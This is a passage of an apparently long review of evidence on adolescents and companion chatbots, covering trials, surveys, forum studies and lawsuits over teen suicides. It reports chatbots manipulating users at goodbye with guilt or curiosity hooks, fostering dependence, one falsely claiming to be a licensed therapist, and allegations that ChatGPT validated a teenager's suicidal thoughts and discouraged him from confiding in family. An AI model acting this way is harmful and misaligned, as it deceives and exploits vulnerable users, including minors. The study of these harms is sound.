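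The study by Kim and colleagues does not establish its conclusion that adolescents found the two styles similarly helpful. The conclusion matters for design because it implies that developers could remove the warmth without making the chatbot less useful. But the average difference in helpfulness was larger than the difference in trust, which the researchers accept as real. They base their conclusion on a test that adjusts for characteristics such as age and gives a P value of 0.082, just above the customary threshold of 0.05. This means that the test could not rule out chance as the explanation for the difference, but it does not show that the two styles are equally helpful.

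Chance is unlikely to explain the 0.41-point difference between the two helpfulness ratings. Their standard deviations, which measure how much individual answers varied, are 1.04 and 1.14. With 284 readers, the standard error of the average difference (the amount by which chance would typically move it) is at most about 0.13, less than a third of the observed difference. The adolescents probably did find the relational chatbot somewhat more helpful, although the transparent one still scored well, at 3.88 out of 5.

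### Who preferred the warmer chatbot

Adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot had poorer family relationships, according to their parents, and reported more anxiety themselves. The questionnaires use a scale on which the general population averages 50 and about two thirds of people score between 40 and 60. Adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot averaged 46.6 for family relationships, compared with 51.9 for those who preferred the transparent one. Their anxiety scores averaged 51.3, compared with 44.9.

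Most adolescents preferred the relational chatbot, so its appeal seems to be general and a little stronger among those with strained relationships. Kim and colleagues describe the relational style as especially appealing to socially and emotionally vulnerable adolescents, but those who preferred it had an anxiety score of 51.3, which is close to average. Their stress score was above average (55.8), but so was the whole sample's (54.6). The unusual group was the 35 or so adolescents who preferred the transparent chatbot, because they were calmer than most.

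The results give only modest support to social compensation. Those who preferred the relational chatbot had poorer peer relationships than those who liked both. But the preference was only weakly linked to feeling isolated and had no clear link with parent-reported depression. This part of the study is a survey, so it cannot show what caused the preference.

Age made little difference between 11 and 15. Younger adolescents trusted the relational chatbot slightly more but did not see it as more human-like. If a poor understanding of AI made children see chatbots as people, the 11-year-olds should have rated it as more human-like than the 15-year-olds did, unless the two ages differ too little in understanding for an effect to show. Boys rated the relational chatbot higher than girls did on all five measures.

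The participants may also have been unusually familiar with chatbots. Of the adolescents, 58% had used a companion app, whereas 9% of the teenagers in Pew's survey used Character.ai, one of the best-known companion apps.

The most important limitation is that the adolescents never talked to either chatbot. They rated closeness with a single question, and a 12-year-old can judge that a chatbot seems close to the student in a story without feeling close to it herself. The survey shows that wording changes adolescents' first impressions of a chatbot, but it took about 15 minutes and had no follow-up, so it did not measure attachment over time. The warm version combined first-person speech, sympathy, promises of loyalty and other features, and the study cannot show which of them mattered most.

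### Varying the warmth in live conversations

Experiments with adults have gone further by having people talk to chatbots for weeks. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted its warmth with a steering vector, a set of numbers that makes a model's replies warmer when added to its internal activity and colder when subtracted. They randomly assigned participants to five versions, ranging from a formal one to one that joked, claimed to have feelings and showed a personal interest in the user.

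On 100-point scales, people with the warm versions felt about 10 points more understood than people with the cold ones. They were also about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and about 6 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. They rated the chatbot as more engaging too, but that gap shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth.

Kirk and colleagues treat wanting something more while liking it less as a possible early sign of dependence. About 23% of participants showed this pattern, with one additional case for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one. Participants could also spend extra time saying goodbye at the end, and 44% did, with no clear difference between the warm and cold groups.

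Attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth, and the warmest version put some people off. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to the peak. A developer who toned down an extremely affectionate chatbot could therefore make users more attached to it.

The live conversations are better evidence than Kim and colleagues' transcripts that chatbots can do without warmth. The adults rated the warm versions 0.22 points out of 100 more helpful than the cold ones, with a plausible range from about 2 points less helpful to 2 points more. The warm versions had no detectable effect on loneliness, social connection, depression or anxiety. They made people feel slightly better straight after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month.

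Half of the participants had a chatbot with access to their earlier conversations. Participants noticed whether their chatbot had this memory, but it had little effect on their attachment. They thought the warm chatbots knew them personally even when those chatbots had no memory of them. This is a problem for legal definitions of AI companions that require memory, such as New York's 2025 definition, because a warm chatbot without memory could create much the same bond.

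A human-sounding voice did not strengthen attachment in another trial. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, reports on 981 adults who used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Participants were randomly assigned to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. For the same amount of use, both voice groups were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent than the text group. The differences in dependence were about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. People assigned personal topics ended up a little lonelier than those who chose their own, but also slightly less dependent.

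Participants who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier, saw less of other people and were more dependent on the chatbot at the end. Longer use may not have caused these outcomes, because the researchers did not assign how long participants used ChatGPT, and people who were becoming lonelier for other reasons may have talked to it more. Loneliness fell slightly on average over the month, as did time with other people. Because every participant used a chatbot, the trial cannot show whether ChatGPT caused either change, and Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the season as other possible causes.

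### Chatbots against games, diaries and people

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 American adults to spend at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with the companion app Replika or, as a control, playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 people who finished, the two groups did not differ in loneliness, social health or relationships with family and friends. The chatbot group wanted company more than the control group after one and two weeks, but this difference was gone by day 21.

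Four weeks after the trial, 22% of the chatbot group who answered a follow-up survey had gone on using Replika, while 62% of the other group had gone on playing the games. This is good evidence that not everyone who tries a companion app gets hooked, but weaker evidence about people who download one because they want a companion. Six of the 65 chatbot users who answered were still using Replika, and at that rate an app with millions of users could have many who are attached to it.

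People who initially said they wanted company were more likely to see human qualities in Replika (a correlation of 0.40), but lonelier people were not (0.03). This narrows Nicholas Epley's theory that people see minds in things when they lack company. A lonely child who has given up on people may not want a chatbot's company either. Participants who saw more of a mind in Replika also said it had helped their relationships more, but their scores on a standard measure of social health did not change any more than other people's.

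Guingrich and Graziano also summarise a five-week trial by Chandra and colleagues with 149 people. Participants encouraged to talk to a chatbot about their lives and feelings became more attached to it than those who used AI as usual, but not more dependent on it. Attachment in adults seems to grow within weeks without necessarily becoming a problem, at least at 10 minutes of use a day.

In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (2026), Li, Folk and colleagues studied 296 students in their first term at university. For two weeks, each student texted daily with an unfamiliar first-year student, chatted with a supportive chatbot called Sam or wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, according to UBC's account of the study, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Sam was no better than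 the journal at reducing loneliness, even though it expressed more empathy than the human partners. Students who chatted with Sam were, however, in a less negative mood than those who kept a journal.

The researchers suspect that people need to give support as well as receive it, and the students responded more to each other's care than to Sam's. De Freitas questions the comparison because the paired students had met briefly in person beforehand and because it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. The meeting is the more serious problem, because it might have led students to hope to see their partners again on campus, which could reduce loneliness by itself.

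Other trials have found more favorable effects from chatbots. De Freitas reports experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a stranger, and more than watching YouTube or writing a journal. The relief recurred each day for a week but did not build up. He also describes a six-week trial in which college students with a wellness chatbot fared better than those without one. In a smaller study, *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes* (2026), Ho, Hu and colleagues had 52 university students in Singapore spend five days chatting with ChatGPT as a friend and five days keeping a journal. Their self-esteem was higher after journaling than after chatting. The study did not measure self-esteem at the start, so the journal may have raised it or the chatbot may have lowered it.

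These results conflict less than they seem to. A conversation with a chatbot can improve someone's mood for an evening without making them less lonely two weeks later. Chatbots also look useful compared with nothing and poor compared with a friendly stranger. For a teenager, the relevant comparison is with what she would otherwise have done. Using a chatbot probably does her little harm if it replaces an hour of scrolling alone, but she may lose a friend if it replaces texting a classmate.

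### What happens at goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) used a language model to play the user and sent 200 farewells to each of six companion apps. On five of the apps, an average of 37% of the replies were attempts to keep the user talking, for example through guilt or by hinting at something interesting. The figure was 59% for PolyBuzz and 26.5% for Character.AI. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did this.

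They then tested the tactics on 1,161 adults, who talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The chatbot replied with either a polite goodbye or one of five manipulative messages, chosen at random. After the polite goodbye, people sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for another 16 seconds. After the chatbot said it wanted to say "one more thing", they sent 3.60 more messages, about 16 times as many, and stayed for another 98 seconds. All five tactics kept people longer than the polite goodbye did.

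People stayed out of curiosity or replied angrily to the pushier messages. Enjoyment explained none of the effect. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, three quarters of users repeated that they wanted to leave, and many of them were just being polite.

The chatbot's plea that it existed only for the user was among its least effective tactics, and guilt did not explain the replies to it. These findings fit poorly with De Freitas's later theory that chatbots retain users by appealing to their wish to care for others. But 15 minutes with a chatbot may be too short for guilt to work, and a user who has talked to the same character for a year might react differently.

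A further experiment with 1,160 adults found that the "one more thing" message worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15, so it seems to work without attachment. In the last experiment, 1,137 adults read the various farewells from a fictional app. The needy and controlling messages made them more inclined to stop using the app and to criticise it, but "one more thing" did not. Companies therefore had the least reason to drop the most effective tactic. Rules that forbid chatbots to claim human feelings would stop the needy messages but not "one more thing".

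### From adults to adolescents

None of these experiments directly compares adolescents with adults using the same chatbot. Kim and colleagues came closest, because parents rated both chatbots on the same scales as their children, but the researchers analysed only the children's ratings. They did compare the two groups' preferences, but the adolescents were choosing for themselves and the parents for someone else. Among adults, Fang and colleagues found that older participants tended to be more dependent on the chatbot at the end of the study, which does not support the idea that younger people are more susceptible. However, this result was exploratory, and the participants' average age was 40.

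The finding most likely to carry over to adolescents is that a chatbot's style affects people's impressions of it. Warm language made a chatbot seem more human to adolescents who read a transcript and to adults who talked to one for a month, so it very likely has some effect on adolescents in live conversation. The curiosity tactic probably carries over too, since it worked on people with no bond to the chatbot. Nobody has shown that either effect is larger in adolescents than in adults. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026), a review of the evidence on young people's wellbeing, warns that findings about young adults do not automatically apply to adolescents, but treats those findings as reason to suspect that highly human-like chatbots may harm adolescents.

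The reassuring results carry over less well to minors. The adults in these trials mostly talked for 5 to 10 minutes a day because researchers paid them to, while a 14-year-old who talks to a character for three hours a night does so by choice. A month is also too short to show what happens to someone still learning to make friends. Like the surveys, the trials were too small to detect rare harms. Even the students who texted strangers, probably the closest in age to minors, had just arrived among thousands of potential friends, while a boy whose classmates avoid him sees the same classmates every day.

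A brief search of 2026 preprints found no randomised trial in which minors talked to a companion chatbot for days or weeks, although one may exist elsewhere. Such trials would be rare for ethical and practical reasons. Researchers who suspect that a product harms children cannot easily justify giving it to children who do not already use it. They would need consent from both parent and child, which tends to exclude teenagers who hide their chatbot use. They would also need to monitor private conversations closely so they could act if a child mentioned suicide, and children who know that adults are reading may say less. Character.AI no longer lets minors hold open-ended chats, so researchers would have to find another service or build their own.

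A trial that reduced exposure would be easier to defend. Researchers could recruit teenagers who already talk to a chatbot most evenings and give half of them a version that doesn't claim to have feelings or pressure them to stay when they want to leave. After several months, they could compare the two groups' loneliness, sleep and time with friends. They would still have to watch for distress, because teenagers attached to the old version might feel its replacement as a loss.

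## Studies over time and accounts of real use

Researchers who cannot assign minors to use a chatbot can study young people who use one by choice. Some survey the same people several times, months apart, to see whether distress came before or after heavy use. Others read what young users write on public forums. Repeated surveys of adolescents are rare, and Nagata and colleagues describe only one in their review of research on mood and anxiety.

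### How a repeated survey can show what came first

Suppose researchers ask the same 1,000 teenagers in March and again in September how lonely they are and how much they talk to chatbots. A common way to analyse the answers is a cross-lagged model, which consists of two equations:

- September chatbot use = a × March chatbot use + b × March loneliness + chance
- September loneliness = c × March loneliness + d × March chatbot use + chance

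The numbers a and c measure how much people's loneliness and chatbot use persist from March to September. The number b measures how well loneliness in March predicts chatbot use in September, and d measures how well use in March predicts loneliness in September. Researchers usually express these numbers in standard deviations. If b is 0.10, then of two girls who chatted equally often in March, the one who was a standard deviation lonelier would probably chat a tenth of a standard deviation more in September. If d is zero, heavy use in March did not go with greater loneliness in September. If only d differs from zero, the use came first. If both are above zero, loneliness and chatbot use may increase each other.

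The model shows the order of events but doesn't prove that one caused another. For example, bullying might lead a boy to use a chatbot within days but make him lonely only months later. His chatbot use would then predict his loneliness without causing it. Questionnaire answers also vary from day to day. If a boy who is usually lonely answers after a good weekend, his heavy chatbot use may reflect his usual state better than his answer does, and the model will wrongly attribute his loneliness to the chatbot when it returns. A newer version, the random-intercept model, estimates each person's usual level and what follows when they depart from it. It needs at least three rounds of questions.

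### Depression came before dependence

The study that Nagata and colleagues describe, *AI Technology panic—is AI Dependence Bad for Mental Health?* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2024), followed 3,843 Chinese adolescents, aged 13 on average, from the spring to the autumn semester of 2022. Students who were one standard deviation more depressed in spring scored 0.104 standard deviations higher on AI dependence in autumn, or less than a tenth of a point on a four-point scale. For anxiety the figure was 0.078. AI dependence in spring did not clearly predict depression or anxiety in autumn (0.018 for both).

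The study included nearly 4,000 students, enough for the second result to limit how large the effect could be. The reported P value of 0.188 implies a standard error of about 0.014, so the true figure for depression probably lies between −0.01 and 0.045. Dependence may have made students slightly more depressed, but that link was probably less than half as strong as the link from depression to dependence.

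Students who were more depressed came to use AI more to escape their problems or avoid being alone, and students who used it for those reasons became more dependent on it. Using AI for entertainment or information did not lead to dependence. This supports social compensation, although escape and avoiding being alone explain only a small part of the link between depression and dependence.

The study is weaker evidence about chatbots than about technology in general. Its questionnaire defined AI to include voice assistants such as Siri and service robots, so a student could score as dependent without having had a long conversation with a program. It also gave ChatGPT and ERNIE Bot as examples, but ChatGPT was not released until the end of November 2022 and ERNIE Bot until 2023, so either the study's dates or the published wording must be wrong. If the dates are right, hardly any of these students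 had used a modern chatbot when they first answered.

Huang and colleagues also used a low threshold for dependence. They counted students as dependent if their average rating on five statements was above 2, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). A student who chose 2 for four statements and 3 for the last would average 2.2 and count as dependent. By this measure, 17% of students were dependent in spring and 24% in autumn. Their conclusion that there is no need for "excessive panic" was reasonable for the products of 2022. They also say that AI shows promise for relieving adolescents' emotional problems, but their study did not test this.

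Research on phones suggests that the one-way pattern may not last. *Pathways linking AI dependence to psychological distress* mentions studies with several rounds in which smartphone addiction and depressive symptoms each predicted the other. Questionnaires on AI dependence may also measure something harmless. In *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students*, a study with three rounds, students who scored higher on dependence were less inclined to avoid unpleasant thoughts and feelings, which was associated with less anxiety. One possible explanation given in the paper is that the scale partly identifies students who work hard with AI on their courses.

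### A year with Character.AI

The longest study of companion chatbots, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI and questioned 439 of them again about a year later. It included no minors. Participants were 18 to 90 years old, with an average age of 30.

The researchers found that people who used chatbots more intensively at the start of the study were later more likely to use them for company and to confide in them. Among the 331 who were still using chatbots, the number who described some kind of companionship rose from 173 to 217. This fits the shift from practical tasks to intimate talk that JCOTS described.

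None of the three measures at the start was directly linked to well-being a year later, but the researchers did find an indirect link. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to still be doing so a year later, when intensive users reported lower well-being. This indirect effect was −0.03 standard deviations for intensity and −0.02 for the other two measures. On a test scored like an IQ test, where a standard deviation is 15 points, −0.03 would be less than half a point.

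Even this small effect is based on chatbot use and well-being reported in the same questionnaire, so it cannot show which came first. The researchers also replaced people's use at follow-up with a weighted average of their use at follow-up and a year earlier. Higher use was still linked to lower well-being, but the link weakened as they gave more weight to the earlier use. A slow harm from chatbots could produce that pattern, but so could unhappy people turning to a chatbot in the weeks when they feel worst.

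Of the original participants, 62.9% did not return, mostly because they had left the website through which the researchers recruited them. The most intensive chatbot users and the happier participants were less likely to return. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but the adjustment cannot correct for heavy users leaving for reasons the researchers did not measure. The raw averages for life satisfaction, 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, are also misleading because the first includes many happier participants who did not take the second survey.

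### A semester of chatbot support

A study of slightly younger people had more mixed results. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* (Hu, 2026) surveyed 1,200 Chinese students aged 17 to 24 three times over one semester. All of them had recently used an AI chat tool. They rated how supported they felt by chatbots, for example whether they felt cared for while using them.

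In the first half of the semester, how supported students felt by chatbots did not clearly predict their later loneliness. In the second half, students who felt more supported were later less lonely, by about 0.9 points on a scale from 8 to 32 for each standard deviation of support. In both halves, however, students who felt more supported were later more anxious about meeting people, and anxious students were later lonelier. This indirect link to more loneliness was fairly weak, at 0.038 standard deviations, compared with 0.166 for the direct link to less loneliness.

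Feeling supported by a chatbot was also linked to less loneliness later among students with strong support from family and friends, but there was no clear link among those with weak support. If chatbots are supposed to make up for missing friends, the benefit went to the wrong students. One possible explanation is that a student with close friends can use a chatbot's advice on how to apologise to one of them, while a student without any has nobody to try it with. Hu did not measure how students used the advice.

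These numbers are uncertain for three reasons. Hu tried the random-intercept model, which would have separated each student's usual level from changes over time, but it did not produce a stable result. The study also did not record how much time students spent with other people. Finally, the reported depression scores are hard to reconcile, because the average and spread were almost the same in the second and third rounds, yet the share of students above the usual screening threshold rose from 55.0% to 72.9%.

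### What young users write about

Young people's own accounts show what they do with chatbots, which questionnaires about "dependence" do not. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (Blake, Carter and Velloso, 2026) analysed discussions among 4,172 users on Character.AI's official server on Discord, a group-chat service. Half of the most engaged users were aged 13 to 17, 61.9% were female or non-binary, and 59% had made their own characters.

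The researchers group what these users wanted into restoration (using a character to manage emotions), exploration (creative experiment) and transformation (working out who one is). Their seven types of character include the Soother, the Narrator and the Trickster, so comfort is only one of the attractions. Blake and colleagues warn that adults easily mistake play for distress, and report that automatic classifiers at the AI company Anthropic often labelled games of Dungeons & Dragons as harmful content.

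The Reddit posts that Namvarpour and colleagues studied are darker, but they also describe benefits. One writer tried different pronouns with a chatbot before using them with people. Another rehearsed romantic conversations and then told a crush how they felt. A third found it easier to describe panic through a scene in a story than to explain it to someone.

Other writers described problems. One kept talking to a chatbot instead of studying for upcoming exams. Another had a panic attack when the site was down, and another sometimes could not remember whether something had happened in a chat or in real life. Some paid for subscriptions they could not bring themselves to cancel. The researchers reworded these accounts to protect the writers.

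Of the 3,930 posts, 1,730 (44%) concerned guilt, stigma, lost study time or loss of control, and 1,553 concerned the comfort of having someone always available. A post could count in both groups. The study is good evidence that these experiences occur, but not of how common they are among teenage users, because the researchers went looking for them. Their search gave extra points to posts that combined attachment with distress, or overuse with attempts to stop. A language model then picked out passages, with instructions to favour dependence, loneliness and trouble at school.

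### What parents notice

*What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) compares posts about young people's use of AI companions from two Reddit communities for teenagers and six for parents, covering January 2023 to July 2026. It shows how different the same habit can look to teenagers and to parents.

| What the post mentioned | Teenagers' forums (1,489 posts) | Parents' forums (139 posts) |
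|---|---|---|
| Use for emotional support or advice | 31% | 19% |
| Romantic or sexual use | 25% | 36% |
| Risk of sexual or otherwise unsuitable content | 6% | 47% |
| Risk of attachment or dependence | 19% | 16% |
| Risk that chatbots replace contact with people | 9% | 9% |
| Benefit of emotional support or company | 27% | 5% |
| Benefit of entertainment or creative work | 12% | 14% |

Berkane and colleagues attribute the differences to what parents can see. Three hours of chatting every night leave a teenager tired, and an explicit message stands out when a parent reads the log. A conversation about a quarrel with a friend does neither, so parents rarely learn of the use teenagers mention most often. Parents' responses fit this account. They mostly restrict access (39% of their posts) or monitor it (37%), and only 3% mention trying a chatbot with the child.

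The explanation is plausible, but some of the same gaps could come from what prompts people to post. Parents tend to ask a forum for help after they discover something, and a sexual conversation is the kind of discovery that would lead them to post. Many were also writing about young children, whereas the teenagers wrote about themselves. The parents' percentages are also based on few posts, with the 16% for attachment representing only 22.

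The teenagers were aware of the risks. They mentioned attachment to chatbots most often, and some raised risks that no parent did, such as chatbots specifying an ideal waist size. Blocking sexual content would address the parents' main worry but not attachment.

### Whether chatbots take time from people

One year-long study has tested the displacement theory. At follow-up, Zhang and colleagues asked participants how much time they spent with other people in person. Those who used chatbots more intensively reported less time with people (−0.17), and those who reported less time with people had lower well-being (0.14 to 0.15). Multiplying the two figures gives the effect that chatbot use would have on well-being by reducing time with people, about −0.02 standard deviations.

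The researchers asked about time with people only once, so they could not tell whether anyone's social life shrank. Suppose a man loses his job, sees less of his former colleagues, feels low and starts talking to a character in the evenings. His answers would fit the theory even though the chatbot had not displaced anyone. To test the theory, the researchers would have had to ask about time with people in both surveys and check whether it fell more among heavy users.

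Guingrich and Graziano's randomised trial found no effect on relationships with family and friends, but it required participants to talk to Replika for only 10 minutes a day. Blake and colleagues cite a company figure of 75 minutes a day for Character.AI users. If heavier use displaces these relationships, the trial may have missed it.

Teenagers' posts suggest that chatbots displace some human contact and can affect more than how teenagers spend their time. In the posts that Berkane and colleagues studied, one teenager no longer dealt with real people, another told ChatGPT everything and parents and friends nothing, and a third felt in competition with Character.AI for a girlfriend's attention. Parents mostly described children who no longer confided in them, and one asked why a child would bring a request to a parent who might refuse when an AI companion never would.

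A chatbot can also bring people together, as it did for the writer whose rehearsals led to a real conversation with a crush. Researchers studying displacement would therefore need to ask teenagers whom they confide in as well as how many hours they spend with them. Nagata and colleagues suggest also collecting data automatically from devices, to rely less on participants' memory.

### Who is missing

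People who post about chatbots differ from people who only use them. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 teenage users feel unable to stop. If one in five of those 50 posts about it, and one in 50 of the other users posts about chatbots, a forum will contain 10 posts from the first group and 19 from the second. About a third of the posts would then describe a problem that affects one user in twenty. These figures are invented, but this kind of skew does occur, and it also makes chatbots look better when enthusiasts gather on a company's own server.

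Surveys give a rough idea of the size of the distortion. Romantic or sexual use came up in 25% of the teenagers' posts in Berkane and colleagues' collection, about three times the 8% in Robb and Mann's survey. The percentages have different bases, because the collection also includes posts that only named a companion app, perhaps to complain that it was down. Going by Berkane and colleagues' totals, only about one in 780 usable posts on the teenagers' forums was about companions.

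Studies of existing users also miss people who have stopped using chatbots. Zhang and colleagues' study required participants to have used Character.AI for more than a month and talked to at least three characters, which excluded anyone who had tried it briefly and lost interest. About three quarters of the participants who returned after a year were still using chatbots, whereas few of the people whom Guingrich and Graziano assigned to use Replika were still using it four weeks after the trial. Studies of established users will therefore find more attachment than exists among everyone who tries a chatbot. They may also miss the worst outcomes if some of the people who were harmed have already quit.

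Huang and colleagues had less of this problem because they questioned whole school classes, including students who hardly used AI. Their result agrees with the surveys in which lonely or depressed young people were more likely to use chatbots for comfort, but they also found that the distress came first. Trouble at home may be part of the cause. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*, a single survey of adolescents, linked emotional abuse to greater anxiety and stronger dependence on AI.

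The experimental results match Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that ordinary use has little average effect on well-being. Fang and colleagues did link longer use to loneliness, but their participants chose how long to chat, as in the Character.AI study.

An average close to zero is compatible with serious trouble for a small number of people, particularly if others benefit. One teenager's forum post, from Berkane and colleagues' collection, described about forty hours with a chatbot over two days, without sleep or food. No trial has assigned anything like that, and the heaviest users in the year-long study were among those least likely to return for the second survey. The repeated surveys, like the trials, were too small to find a small group in serious trouble, and none of them followed minors who used companion chatbots.

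## Deaths, lawsuits and what single cases can show

Surveys and trials are most likely to miss the most troubled users. Much of what the public knows about these users comes from lawsuits in which families quote months of chat records. Two cases about teenagers have drawn the most attention, one against Character.AI and one against OpenAI.

### Sewell Setzer III

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to characters on Character.AI. The last character imitated Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, according to the complaint as summarised in *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit* (Brittain, 2025). JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) notes that he had been struggling with his mental health.

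His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in October 2024 and later testified before a US Senate subcommittee. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), she says that the chatbot acted as a romantic partner, engaged in sexual role play and falsely claimed to be a licensed psychotherapist. She also says that when her son confided suicidal thoughts, it never told him that it was not human or that he should talk to a person, and that the service had no means of alerting an adult.

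On his last night, Garcia's son asked the character what it would say if he came home to it right away, and it replied, "Please do, my sweet king." The line is ordinary in a love story, and a program continuing the story will stay in character. But he had already written about suicide, which was a reason to stop the story. The public record of that night is incomplete. Garcia testified that she could not read his final messages because the company called them trade secrets, although her lawyers had seen them.

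Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, answered mainly by arguing that the US Constitution protects a chatbot's words as free speech. Google, which Garcia accused of helping to develop the technology, asked the judge to rule that it could not be liable for doing so. Neither argument concerns whether the chatbot contributed to the death.

No jury will consider that question unless the case reopens. Duffy, in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, reports that a filing of 7 January 2026 disclosed Garcia's settlement with the company, its founders and Google, and that the defendants also settled four other cases. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, describes the agreement as one "in principle". The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement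 or show good cause to reopen the case. Character.AI had ended open-ended chats for minors about six weeks before the filing.

### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after about seven months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. According to the family's law firm, Edelson PC (2026), they allege in the complaint that GPT-4o, the model he used, made him psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that it gave him information about methods.

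The family also claims, according to Fortune (2025), that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, because the company put engagement first. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes the argument that OpenAI could already block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm.

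OpenAI responds that ChatGPT directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, and that he misused the product. The company has also acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken during long conversations. The referrals support both sides, since they show that ChatGPT often did what it was supposed to do, but also that it repeatedly detected the danger and the conversations continued.

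The case has not reached trial. In February 2026, a judge combined it with similar lawsuits, over the family's objection, and paused them all until another judge took charge. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that the new judge, Ethan Schulman, was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August. Reports from early December give no trial date.

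A main dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. A company can be liable for harm caused by a defective product even if it was careful, but people harmed by a service usually have to prove carelessness. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls ChatGPT a service, while the families argue that putting emotional intimacy before safety is a product defect.

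### Whether a chatbot's words are speech

The best-known ruling so far came in the Garcia case, on 21 May 2025. Character Technologies had argued that the First Amendment, which limits the power of US courts to penalise speech, protected a chatbot's replies as it protects other media. The federal judge, Anne Conway, let most of the case go ahead. At this early stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's account is true and considers only whether the law would allow the claims, so Conway's order did not decide what caused Setzer's death.

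According to Courthouse News, Conway wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". They had to show how a chatbot resembles a protected medium, not just say that it does. A novelist, for example, chooses a character's words, but nobody at Character.AI wrote the sentences that Setzer received. The Free Speech Center reports that Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", which left the company free to make the argument again.

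She also allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* calls this puzzling, because Character AI is not the listener and it is unclear whether the company claims to be the publisher. It is also hard to see what users have a right to receive if the chatbot's words turn out not to be speech.

Supporters and critics both tended to treat the order as broader than it was. In Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), Garcia's lawyers said it reached the core issue of whether the language model was a defective product, but Conway had only let them try to prove this. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that the ruling got the speech question wrong. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, FIRE, a free speech advocacy group, calls the judge's analysis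 cursory and explains that the company had no automatic right to appeal immediately. With the case settled, the order remains one trial judge's provisional view, which other courts can reject.

### How many cases there are

Press reports and court filings document at least five suicides of minors after long exchanges with chatbots. Two of the minors were Setzer and Raine. A third, a 13-year-old girl in Colorado who used Character.AI, died in 2023. The other two, 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey and 15-year-old Mathias Habib from Lebanon, used ChatGPT. Habib died in April 2026.

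Journalists, volunteers and law firms compile the public lists of deaths "linked to chatbots" from news stories and lawsuits, not from health records. A death appears only if somebody finds the chats, connects them with the death and speaks publicly. Habib's family had no information for three months while Lebanese police examined his devices. Other families may never look, or may keep what they find private. The lists also include many adults, as well as killings and an accidental overdose.

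Counts of lawsuits are larger. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), which combined the OpenAI cases, names 12. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13, probably because the judge left out one lawsuit for lack of proper notice. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) put the total at about two dozen in July, and Focal News reported 33 on 1 December.

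Most of these cases may concern adults. Fortune (2025) reported on seven lawsuits filed together that November for six adults and one teenager, Lacey. Four of the seven people had died by suicide. The other three lawsuits alleged different harms, so "33 lawsuits" does not mean 33 deaths. In a separate federal case about a murder-suicide, the judge reasoned that a company's knowledge of the risk of self-harm may differ from its knowledge of the risk of harm to others, according to the Daily Journal.

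The lawsuits are also not independent evidence. Two law firms brought all seven November cases, and their joint filing makes the same accusations in each about memory, human-like manners and flattery. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes separate lawsuits that eight state attorneys general announced on the same day in October. The states share lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages. The number of lawsuits depends on how lawyers find and group clients, so a rise from 12 to 33 is not evidence that deaths have nearly tripled.

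### What one case can show

A detailed case can reveal a possible mechanism. Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026), in *CoMPASS*, see a pattern in the Setzer and Raine cases. The user expresses a little affection or dependence, the chatbot accepts it, and the user goes slightly further in the next message. After many steps, the chatbot goes along with a relationship it would have refused at the start.

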